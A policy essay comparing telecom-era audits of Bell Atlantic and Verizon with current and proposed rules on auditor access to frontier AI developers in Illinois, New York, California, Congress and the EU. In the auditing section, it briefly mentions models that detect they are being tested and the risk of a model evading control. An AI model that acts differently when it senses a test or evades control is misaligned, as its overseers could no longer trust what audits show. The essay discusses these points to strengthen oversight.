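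The Justice Department thought it disagreed with the state commission mainly about timing. The department wanted the remaining problems fixed before approval, while the commission was prepared to rely on penalties afterwards.

### What the test could not detect

KPMG concluded in its final report, published on 6 August 1999, that Bell Atlantic's systems could handle reasonable, anticipated commercial volumes. In Bell Atlantic's *Independent Auditor's Final Report Shows New York Local Network Open to Competitors* (1999), an executive said there could be "no doubt that we serve our wholesale customers well every day". Within months, entrants reported large numbers of missing order notices. Keffer (2000), in *From the Back Office to the Front Lines OSS*, says that Bell Atlantic's systems lost more than 25,000 of AT&T's orders in December and January, and that AT&T had to open trouble tickets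 for over 40% of its January orders. Keffer was an AT&T lawyer, but his figures fit the much larger totals that Bell Atlantic gave the FCC for all entrants.

KPMG's volume test may have set its maximum load too low. It used 150% of the past peak, which is a weak guide if entrants are about to grow much faster than that, and the number of fully leased lines nationwide rose more than fivefold during 2000.

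The test may also have covered too little of the process each order goes through. The Massachusetts Department of Telecommunications and Energy warned in its plan that KPMG could not practically test some things live, including high volumes of orders carried through to installation, orders with very long waiting times and equipment failures. KPMG would instead rely on interviews, old performance reports or observation of real orders. A tester with these limits can send thousands of orders into a system without following them all to a working line and a billing notice, and late billing notices were among the failures in New York.

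Bell Atlantic could also tell which orders came from the tester, because they arrived on dedicated circuits. KPMG took several precautions against special treatment:

- It accepted only documents that were generally available to all entrants.
- The state commission monitored its calls with Bell Atlantic.
- Entrants could join its conference calls.
- It observed the service that real entrants received during the test.

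The last of these was probably the most useful, because it gave KPMG something to compare its own treatment with. There is no sign that Bell Atlantic favoured the test orders, but none of the precautions could rule out favouritism. An AI developer that sets up an auditor's account will likewise know who is using it.

Even a perfect test would have gone out of date. Keffer pointed out that carriers kept changing their software and regulators kept adding services that the software had to handle. A state well into a test might be reluctant to go back and include a new system. According to Channel Futures, entrants in New Jersey complained that the planned test would start with software Bell Atlantic was about to replace.

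In some cases the statistics made it easy to pass. KPMG Consulting's *Verizon Virginia, Inc. OSS Evaluation Project* (2002) explains that its statistical tests assumed Verizon met the standard. A result counted against Verizon only if a company that met the standard would have had at most a 5% chance of getting it.

A test with a small number of orders can pass a carrier that performs much worse than the standard allows. Suppose the standard allows 5% of orders to be late and the carrier is late with 15%. If the tester places 20 orders and fails the carrier only when at least four are late, the carrier will pass about 65% of the time. If the tester places 200 orders and fails the carrier when 16 or more are late, the carrier will almost never pass.

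KPMG also sometimes marked an item "Satisfied" for practical reasons when the statistical result was unfavorable to Verizon. An AT&T statistician told Kentucky's regulators that KPMG's test of BellSouth in Georgia had produced too little evidence to support many of its conclusions. AT&T was opposing BellSouth at the time, but small samples are a real weakness in any such test.

Keffer recommended that regulators keep using outside tests, but back them with strong penalties and follow each one with a period of real commercial use before entrants began full-scale operations. His advice seems right, since many of the faults in New York appeared only when entrants sent large numbers of real orders.

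### The dispute over Pennsylvania

Entrants also wanted to run their own tests alongside KPMG's. On 2 September 1999, four weeks after the New York report, MCI WorldCom (1999) asked Pennsylvania's regulators to let it do so, complaining that Bell Atlantic had refused. Carl Giesy, the company's regional policy director, argued that KPMG could not judge how well Bell Atlantic filled orders because KPMG had no real customers. This was overstated, because KPMG's New York test had included filling orders on test accounts. But MCI WorldCom also said that its side-by-side tests in New York had found important problems that KPMG would have missed.

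Bell Atlantic (1999) answered the same day. Daniel Whelan, who ran its Pennsylvania business, called the request an "obvious stalling tactic" by a company that wanted to keep Bell Atlantic out of long distance. He said that the systems had already passed in New York, that Pennsylvania's regulators had ordered a three-month commercial trial to follow KPMG's test, and that more testing would only drag out the process.

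Both companies had a financial interest in the timetable, because Bell Atlantic could not enter MCI WorldCom's main business until it passed the testing. Still, MCI WorldCom had asked to test at the same time as KPMG, which need not have taken longer. The New York failures a few months later suggest MCI WorldCom was right about the limits of KPMG's method. The commercial trial that Whelan mentioned was a reasonable alternative, close to what Keffer later recommended.

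KPMG's draft report for Pennsylvania covered 569 test points. According to Verizon (formerly Bell Atlantic), KPMG found that none of the remaining unsatisfied or incomplete items had "a material adverse impact on competition".

### The audit every two years

Section 272 of the Act set the rules for the separate affiliate through which an approved Bell company sold long-distance service. The affiliate had to have its own employees and accounts, and to deal with the Bell company at arm's length. The Bell company could not give the affiliate better prices or faster service than it gave outsiders. Under section 272(d), the Bell company had to obtain and pay for an audit every two years to check compliance with these rules.

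An independent auditor did the work, supervised by a joint team from the FCC and the state commissions. The FCC's staff had drawn up the audit programme in consultation with the states, the Bell companies and other interested parties. A coalition of Bell companies had submitted a model for the programme, which had been public since 1997. After each approval, the staff met the company and the states again to revise it.

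The FCC's *Accounting Safeguards Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2002) explains that the staff chose an "agreed-upon procedures" audit. The auditor follows a fixed list of steps and reports everything it finds, but leaves regulators and the public to judge whether the company obeyed the law. In the main alternative, the auditor gives an opinion, but the report usually leaves out the testing procedures. The FCC's choice gave readers more facts, but a report with those facts removed was of very little use.

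The Act set different levels of access for the auditor, the regulators and the public. The auditor and the regulators could see the accounts and records of the company and its affiliates. Section 272(d)(3)(B) also let regulators see the auditor's working papers, which included ledgers, loan and lease agreements, and minutes of board meetings. Regulators could use these papers to check whether the auditor had done its job properly, and the FCC noted that without this rule an auditor might have tried to withhold them. The public received only the results, which the auditor had to submit to the FCC and the states. The FCC and the states had to make the results available for inspection, and anyone could comment.

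### Forty redacted pages

Verizon submitted the first of these reports on 11 June 2001, with a supplement a week later. It covered the company's long-distance business in New York during 2000. Verizon asked the FCC to keep information on 40 of the 132 pages confidential, and filed a public version without it. In August, AT&T and CompTel asked to see the withheld information.

One redaction shows why they objected. The auditor had compared how quickly Verizon served outsiders and its own operations, but the public version showed only the results for outsiders, so nobody outside the company and the regulators could tell whether Verizon had met the parity rule. Verizon had also removed parts of its replies to the auditor's findings.

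Verizon argued that the information would reveal its affiliate's finances, plans and success in attracting customers, and that its long-distance rivals did not have to publish anything similar. The second point had some force. The FCC replied that Congress had deliberately demanded more openness from the Bell companies because of their dominant position in local service. It also found that:

- the statute plainly required publication of the results
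- the public could not make useful comments without the missing facts
- the figures were totals and summaries, and were already more than a year old
- Verizon had not explained how each piece of information would harm it.

The FCC issued this refusal on 10 January 2002 and ordered the full report's release within ten days, unless Verizon went to court. Five days later, instead of going to court, Verizon asked the FCC to reconsider the order and to suspend it in the meantime. The FCC postponed the release by ten business days to consider these requests. It rejected both on 9 April, almost ten months after Verizon had submitted the report. The full text probably stayed sealed until then, when the events it described were 15 to 27 months old.

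SBC made a similar request for its first report, which dealt mainly with Texas. It warned that if it lost, it "certainly will not willingly agree to any procedures in future audits" that put confidential information in the report. The FCC refused the request in *In re Accounting Safeguards Under Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2002), finding that publication would not reduce the flow of audit information. SBC's threat was weaker than it sounded, because the audit was compulsory and the FCC's staff controlled the programme. But it shows how a company could try to keep awkward facts out of an audit when the parties settle what the auditor will examine.

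| Report | What the company wanted to withhold | Submitted | FCC's first refusal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon's first | Information on 40 of 132 pages | June 2001 | 10 January 2002 | 7 months |
| SBC's first | Information on 39 of 93 pages | 17 December 2001 | 5 September 2002 | Almost 9 months |
| Verizon's second | Volumes of certain services, and numbers of customers changing long-distance company | 12 June 2003 | 8 August 2003 | 8 weeks |

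For its second report, Verizon repeated the arguments that had failed the year before. It also asked the FCC to limit access through a protective agreement, an idea the agency had already rejected twice. The FCC's *Section 272(d) Biennial Audit of Verizon Communications, Inc* (2003) refused in only four pages. By then the agency's enforcement staff could rely on the earlier rulings, which explains the shorter delay. Verizon lost nothing by asking again, since the Act set no penalty for an unjustified claim of confidentiality and the information stayed sealed while the FCC considered the claim.

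### What the audits found

The FCC's first refusal indicates some of what Verizon's auditor had found. The auditor could not confirm that the affiliate had obtained certain assets independently of the Bell company. The auditor also listed transactions at prices other than full cost, and bills that the affiliate had not paid. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, or could mean that Verizon was subsidising its affiliate. The refusals decided only what the public could read. They contained no finding that a company had broken section 272 and no penalty, so they do not show whether the audits changed the companies' conduct.

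The FCC had to bring charges within one year of a violation, which made penalties harder to impose. Verizon's first report covered 2000 but arrived in June 2001, so any violation that had ended before June 2000 was already too old. The limit had passed for the rest of 2000 by the time of the FCC's first refusal in January 2002, so rivals' comments on the full report could not have led to an ordinary fine unless a violation had continued or Verizon had agreed to extra time. The second report had the same problem, since it covered 2001 and 2002 but did not arrive until June 2003.

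Most of the rules the auditor was checking were also temporary. Under the U.S. Code, the separate-affiliate requirements lapsed three years after a company won approval unless the FCC extended them, though some duties to treat outsiders equally continued. In New York, the requirements lapsed at the end of 2002, about eight months after Verizon lost its bid to keep the first report sealed and about six months before the second report arrived.

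## What access must AI developers give auditors today?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier developers to give third-party safety auditors access to their models or records. Illinois enacted the first such requirement in July, but it doesn't start until 2028. In the European Union, regulators can already demand access to a model. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026.

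### What an auditor could ask to see

The least demanding form of access lets an auditor send the model requests and read the answers, as any customer can. This shows how the finished product behaves in the cases the auditor thinks to try. But if the product refuses to give instructions for making a dangerous virus, the auditor can't tell whether the model can't produce them or whether a safeguard, such as a separate filter that scans requests, blocked the answer. To find out, the auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards, and then a chance to attack the safeguards themselves.

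Auditors need the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output, to answer some questions. An auditor who can run experiments on the weights can retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities that safety training suppressed, or check its internal activity for signs that it has detected a test. Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, and logs can show what the model did inside the company before its release. The auditor needs minutes, messages and interviews to learn whether managers followed the company's safety policy when they approved a launch.

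Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade an audit by how much confidence readers can place in its conclusions:

- At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on the company's word, and looks at risks across the whole company.
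- At level 3, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted.
- At level 4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

The recommended baseline for frontier AI is level 1, and the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies is level 2. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for the next few years every audit will depend partly on the developer's honesty about which records exist, as KPMG depended on Bell Atlantic's original order records.

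Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI models. They could gain from compulsory audits, but they also know the current arrangements well. Developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can also substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have secrets worth protecting. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise what the developer can't share directly. Such summaries would need care, because the auditor would have to trust both the summary and whoever chose the documents that went into it.

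### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Its audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

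Under section 10(d), the company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Section 10 covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, regular summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, and a ban on misleading statements about risk. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, so the audit requirement doesn't cover it.

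The auditor mostly checks whether the company has followed a plan it wrote itself. The Act lists ten subjects the plan must address but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a developer could improve its chances of a good audit result by promising less.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing materials, and let the auditor read them only on its premises.

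These powers help protect model weights and methods for defeating safeguards, which a developer could never recall once they were stolen or leaked. But they could also make an audit much weaker. An auditor who reads thousands of pages of test logs without taking notes will struggle to compare documents or defend a finding that the developer disputes. In the Bell companies' audits, regulators could read the auditor's working papers, but if an Illinois developer bans notes, few such papers will exist.

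The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience with technical experts in frontier model safety, but no public body has to approve the choice.

The Bell companies also paid for their audits, but regulators supervised the work and controlled the list of steps. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer settle the plan between themselves. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason not to press hard for a missing document. The Illinois General Assembly adopted neither of the measures that Brundage and colleagues want: standard terms of engagement, to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between developers and audit firms.

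The auditor's report must describe any important departures from section 10, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and must give its reasons for them, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

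The two state offices can request access to the report, but again only in redacted form. The law firm DLA Piper concludes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted text. Legislators did expect that the state might sometimes obtain it, since they exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public-records requests. The state could obtain the unredacted text in a lawsuit, for example.

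When Verizon tried to keep 40 pages of its first audit from the public, the FCC already had the full report and could judge each confidentiality claim. An Illinois official who doubts an AI developer's redaction may have to rely on the developer's description of it.

### What the Illinois Act leaves undefined

The Act gives no definition or limit for several points that an auditor and a developer are likely to dispute:

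- what makes a document "reasonably necessary", and whose judgment counts
- whether "materials" include a model to test, its weights, internal systems or interviews with staff
- how soon the developer must hand anything over
- when the audit must finish
- how strict a security protocol can be before it defeats the audit
- how large a failure is compatible with having "substantially complied"
- which "internal controls" the auditor must assess.

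The lack of dates could help a developer that wants to delay. The Act requires developers to hire an auditor annually, so a developer might wait until late in 2028 to hire one. The 30-day deadline for publication starts only when the developer receives the report, so any delay in the audit also delays publication.

The word "materials" could cause the same kind of argument as "impair" did in the 1996 Act, because it can reasonably be read to include or exclude access to staff. An auditor could say that it includes staff, because the report must assess whether the company has given the responsible senior people real authority, and documents alone seldom show that. The Illinois Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, and auditors in other fields routinely interview managers. A developer could answer that "materials" ordinarily means documents and files, and that legislators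 who wanted interviews could have added them. It could also point to a federal bill, dated about two weeks after the governor signed the Illinois Act, that repeats much of the Illinois wording but expands "materials" to "materials, records, personnel, systems".

Suppose that in 2028 an auditor asks for the logs of a model that employees use but customers can't yet buy, and the developer offers a summary instead. The Act provides no arbitrator for this dispute, and it doesn't authorise the emergency management agency to write rules on access. The auditor can keep negotiating, resign, complain to the attorney general, or finish the work and state in the report that it saw only a summary.

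Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and only for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Punishable failures include failing to have an audit "as required by subsection (d)", but refusing access isn't listed. To penalize a refusal, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the logs isn't the audit the Act requires. That argument looks fairly strong, because the right of access is part of subsection (d), but establishing it would take a lawsuit, and the auditor wouldn't have the logs in the meantime.

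For the smallest company the Illinois Act covers, $1 million is less than one day's revenue. It is also slightly less than the $1.2 million limit on FCC fines that Michael Powell asked Congress to raise in 2001. When an entrant's request for access failed under the 1996 Act, a state commission at least had to settle the open issues within nine months of the original request, whereas an Illinois auditor has no similar recourse.

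### Capable models below the threshold

The Illinois audit may also miss some of the most capable models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier.

"Most" suggests that at least one model exceeded 10²⁶ operations, in which case Anthropic would be a large frontier developer and would need an annual audit. But its framework and its reports on new models would have to cover only its "frontier models", meaning those above that threshold. An auditor checking compliance would have little claim to the training records or test results of a model below it, even if that model was the best available when it came out.

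How operations are counted will cause further arguments. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. For example, a developer might use 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. An update that takes another 2 × 10²⁵ would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model, even if the model changed very little. The auditor would need the computing records to check the total, and the developer could reply that records of a model it considers exempt aren't "reasonably necessary".

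Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. If that continues, developers will need less computing power each year to reach the same capability, and a fixed threshold will miss more capable models unless developers keep making their training runs larger. The Illinois emergency management agency can recommend changes in its annual reports from 2029, but only legislators can make those changes.

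The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ training operations. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation on other grounds. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the Illinois definition but within the European one.

### How the other rules compare

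The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. "Access disputes" means any procedure for settling what the auditor may see, other than an ordinary government lawsuit.

| Rule and status | Binding? | Scope of access | Choice of auditor | Deadline | Access disputes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, signed July 2026 | Yes, from 2028 | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Developer | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
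| New York bills, not enacted | No | "Reasonably necessary" materials; state to set the level of access | Developer; state-accredited firms only from 2029 | Yearly; access rules due by 1 July 2028 | None, but state rules could add one | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | On auditors only | No right of access; report must state gaps | Whoever commissions the audit, from a state register | Registration required from 1 January 2029 | None | Removal from the register |
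| Great American AI Act, a draft that a later bill replaced | No | "Sufficient access to company materials", in the sponsors' summary | Developer, from licensed firms | Every six months | None reported | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, not enacted | No | "Reasonably necessary" materials, records, staff and systems | Developer; licensed firms for assessments of the largest companies | Yearly audit; assessments at least every six months for the largest | None; 30-day review of redactions for the largest | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
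| EU AI Act, in force | Yes | The regulator can demand access to the model, including source code | European Commission | Set in each request | Talks before a request; EU courts afterwards | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, in use since 2025 | Voluntary | Enough for outside evaluators to test the model | Developer | Before release, with exceptions | None | None of its own |
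| White House accord, signed September 2026 | Voluntary | Not specified in the published milestones | Developer | Hire by 31 December 2026 | None announced | None announced |

### New York would let the state define access

Identical bills introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May and the New York State Assembly (2026) on 29 July would require an annual check of whether a large developer has followed its framework. Both went to committee. They will lapse at the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in January.

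The bills use the phrase "reasonably necessary", but they also require a state office to specify by regulation the level of access that developers must provide, and to review its rules every year. A developer could challenge the regulation in court, as the incumbent carriers challenged the FCC's lists, but an auditor would not have to renegotiate the meaning of the phrase in each audit. But the rules wouldn't be due until July 2028, so any earlier audit would depend on the general wording.

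New York would also give the developer less control over the results. The auditor would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the audit's findings. The auditor, not the developer, would publish the summary within 60 days of finishing the report, and state officials could inspect the full text. The penalties are as low as in Illinois but would apply to any breach of the audit section, including refusal of access.

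### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom approved two California laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to be audited. The first, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not review their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

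The law's most useful rule on access requires the audit report to describe "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". A developer could still refuse a request for access, but readers of the report would learn of the refusal. The law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, so it may have few readers. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from the detailed list of what the report must contain.

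California also requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. Illinois lets a developer forbid an auditor to keep anything. If a developer does so, a single audit might not satisfy both states.

The second law, which appears in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". It states that developers do not have to use one. However, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, so a developer worried about lawsuits might choose to have one.

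### The federal bill has daily penalties

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), federally licensed firms would have audited large developers every six months, but the audit rules would have expired after three years. In a summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the sponsors promised these firms "sufficient access to company materials". That standard would have been no clearer than the Illinois wording.

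According to Policy Gradients, the draft drew heavy criticism because it would override state laws, and its sponsors replaced it in July with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported on 10 September that it had not advanced. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

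The bill has two levels of scrutiny. A large developer would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, and could restrict notes and copying in the same way. A developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed firm. That firm would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and whether it had followed its own plan.

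For the very large companies, the bill closes several gaps in the Illinois Act. Access must be "timely" and "upon request", and it covers staff and systems. Security protocols must be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The assessment report must describe any material limit on access, and it goes to the government and the company at the same time. Officials can read the unredacted report and its supporting materials. If an official thinks a public redaction is too broad, the Commerce Department has 30 days to review it.

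Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that unlawfully withheld records for 90 days could owe up to $90 million, whereas in Illinois it would probably owe at most $1 million for a first violation. Even $90 million might be bearable for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. A court could also order the company to comply.

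The bill still has no quick way to decide what is "reasonably necessary". Its 30-day review applies to redactions, so an auditor denied a set of logs would have to persuade the federal attorney general, or a participating state attorney general, to sue. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, though the department is more likely to need to lower it if Kaplan is right about algorithms.

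MLex reports that the bill would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on third-party auditing. If passed, it could therefore block New York's proposal. Illinois would let a developer comply through an equivalent federal audit law if the state's emergency management agency approved that law for that purpose.

### In Europe the regulator can demand access

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has received are insufficient to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access through the developer's ordinary API or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Act doesn't require developers to hire an auditor every year.

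Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards, which might settle practical problems or cause delay. Failing to provide access is itself an offence, punishable by a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

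This is the strongest right of access in the table, but an evaluator gets access only when the Commission decides to use that right. Routine outside testing depends on the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before its release. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none.

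Signatories also promise that, after a release, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This promise is more specific than anything in the Illinois Act, although "adequate" is also open to dispute. It covers access to the model, so it would not entitle an evaluator to minutes or interviews. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign.

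### The White House accord sets a date for hiring

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Donald Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

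The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that by 31 December each company would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

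Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published milestones also set no date for giving them access. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then spend months negotiating what the auditor may see. The 1996 Act had a similar weakness, since its deadlines covered reaching an agreement but not carrying it out.

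The accord could still produce useful evidence before any American audit law takes effect. The new auditors will have to negotiate access to records, systems and staff with six companies at about the same time, roughly a year before the Illinois duty begins. Outsiders will learn from these negotiations only if the companies or their auditors publish the access terms, which the announced commitments don't require.

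## Have AI developers resisted audit access so far?

No frontier developer has yet had to admit an auditor under an American safety law, so the evidence comes from lawsuits over other disclosure laws, lobbying over audit clauses, and how developers have treated evaluators they invited in. Industry groups have worked hard to keep compulsory audits out of legislation, although two leading developers backed the Illinois Act. Developers gave outside evaluators much more access in 2026 than before, but kept a great deal of control over what the public could read.

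### Few lawsuits, and apparently none against an audit duty

The closest parallel to the carriers' litigation is a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

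The free-speech argument had worked before, in 2024, when a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies, including Musk's X, report how they moderated hate speech and similar content. A developer could use that ruling against the part of the Illinois Act that requires it to publish a summary and a redacted audit report. Showing logs to an auditor in private would be harder to describe as speech. A developer would more likely object to that access on trade-secret grounds, but the security protocols that Illinois lets it impose already address much of that concern.

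The federal government has also challenged state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest them in court. In April 2026, the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado over a law that addressed discrimination by AI systems and required companies to make disclosures. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026.

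In June, the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) described Illinois as one of several states regulating AI six months after Trump had warned them not to. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, also notes the administration's strong opposition to such laws. Yet by early December nobody appeared to have challenged the audit duty in court. An industry group filed two suits against Illinois, but they concerned taxes, according to Law360's *Lawsuits Challenge New Ill. Taxes On Digital Ads, Social Media*.

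The incumbent carriers won a suspension of the FCC's rules within fifty days, whereas the Illinois Act is now five months old. That difference is weaker evidence of developers' attitudes than it might seem, because the FCC's rules threatened the carriers' revenue immediately, while no Illinois auditor can demand anything before 2028. A company that sued now would have to object to a request nobody has made. It may also see little need to sue over a phrase as loose as "reasonably necessary", since it can argue about the meaning with each auditor.

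### How audit clauses left the earlier bills

Lobbying has affected audit requirements more than litigation has. Four state bills have included a yearly outside audit of frontier developers and reached a decisive stage.

| Bill | Planned start of audits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 2026 | Governor Newsom vetoed the whole bill |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 2030 | Legislators removed the audit clause before passing the bill |
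| New York RAISE Act (2025) | After the law took effect | Negotiators removed the audit clause |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 2028 | Governor Pritzker signed it with the audit clause |

The two California bills failed to create an audit requirement for different reasons. Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, so his veto doesn't show that he opposed audits. The next year's bill kept its requirements for published safety frameworks and incident reports but lost its audit requirement, even though developers would have had more than four years to prepare for it.

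*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York negotiators "quietly stripped" the audit clause after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. The center favours stronger regulation, and because the talks were private, there is little evidence of which argument or threat decided the matter. Still, both states kept requirements that companies describe their own conduct and dropped the requirement that an outsider check those descriptions.

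The industry split over Illinois's AI audit bill. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), all trade groups, opposed it. They called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. In 2001, the CCIA had supported higher fines for telephone companies, when most of its members stood to benefit from the access duty rather than be bound by it.

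The trade groups had a point about standards, since Brundage and colleagues think auditors can't yet provide the two highest levels of assurance. But Illinois asks for an easier check, on whether the company followed its own published plan, and auditors in other industries have long done that kind of work. A shortage of AI auditors is also partly due to the lack of any law requiring companies to hire them.

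Most of the Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. NYU Stern considers that enough time to train auditors and develop methods. The delay also gives opponents two legislative sessions to weaken the audit duty before anyone has to comply. *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reported the day after the signing that technology lobbyists planned to seek "tweaks" before the law took effect. The audit was a likely target, since *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* (Berlinger and Correa, 2026) had singled it out as the part that some industry groups still disputed.

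The endorsements are limited evidence of Anthropic's and OpenAI's intentions. Both were already letting outsiders assess them, so a modest audit would require little extra from them and would impose the same burden on less willing rivals. The Bell companies also backed the 1996 Act, then began fighting its rules within months. A trial audit before 2028, which Levi and colleagues advise companies to consider, would be better evidence because it would show whether the two developers were prepared to hand over records.

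### Political money on both sides

People and companies in the AI industry have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single, light set of federal rules to replace state laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta has separately put tens of millions of dollars into political groups focused on state elections.

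Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Auditors have one wealthy ally in politics, as entrants had AT&T and MCI, but the other side has several times as much money. By comparison, de Figueiredo and Edwards counted about $22 million in telecommunications contributions to state legislative candidates over eight years.

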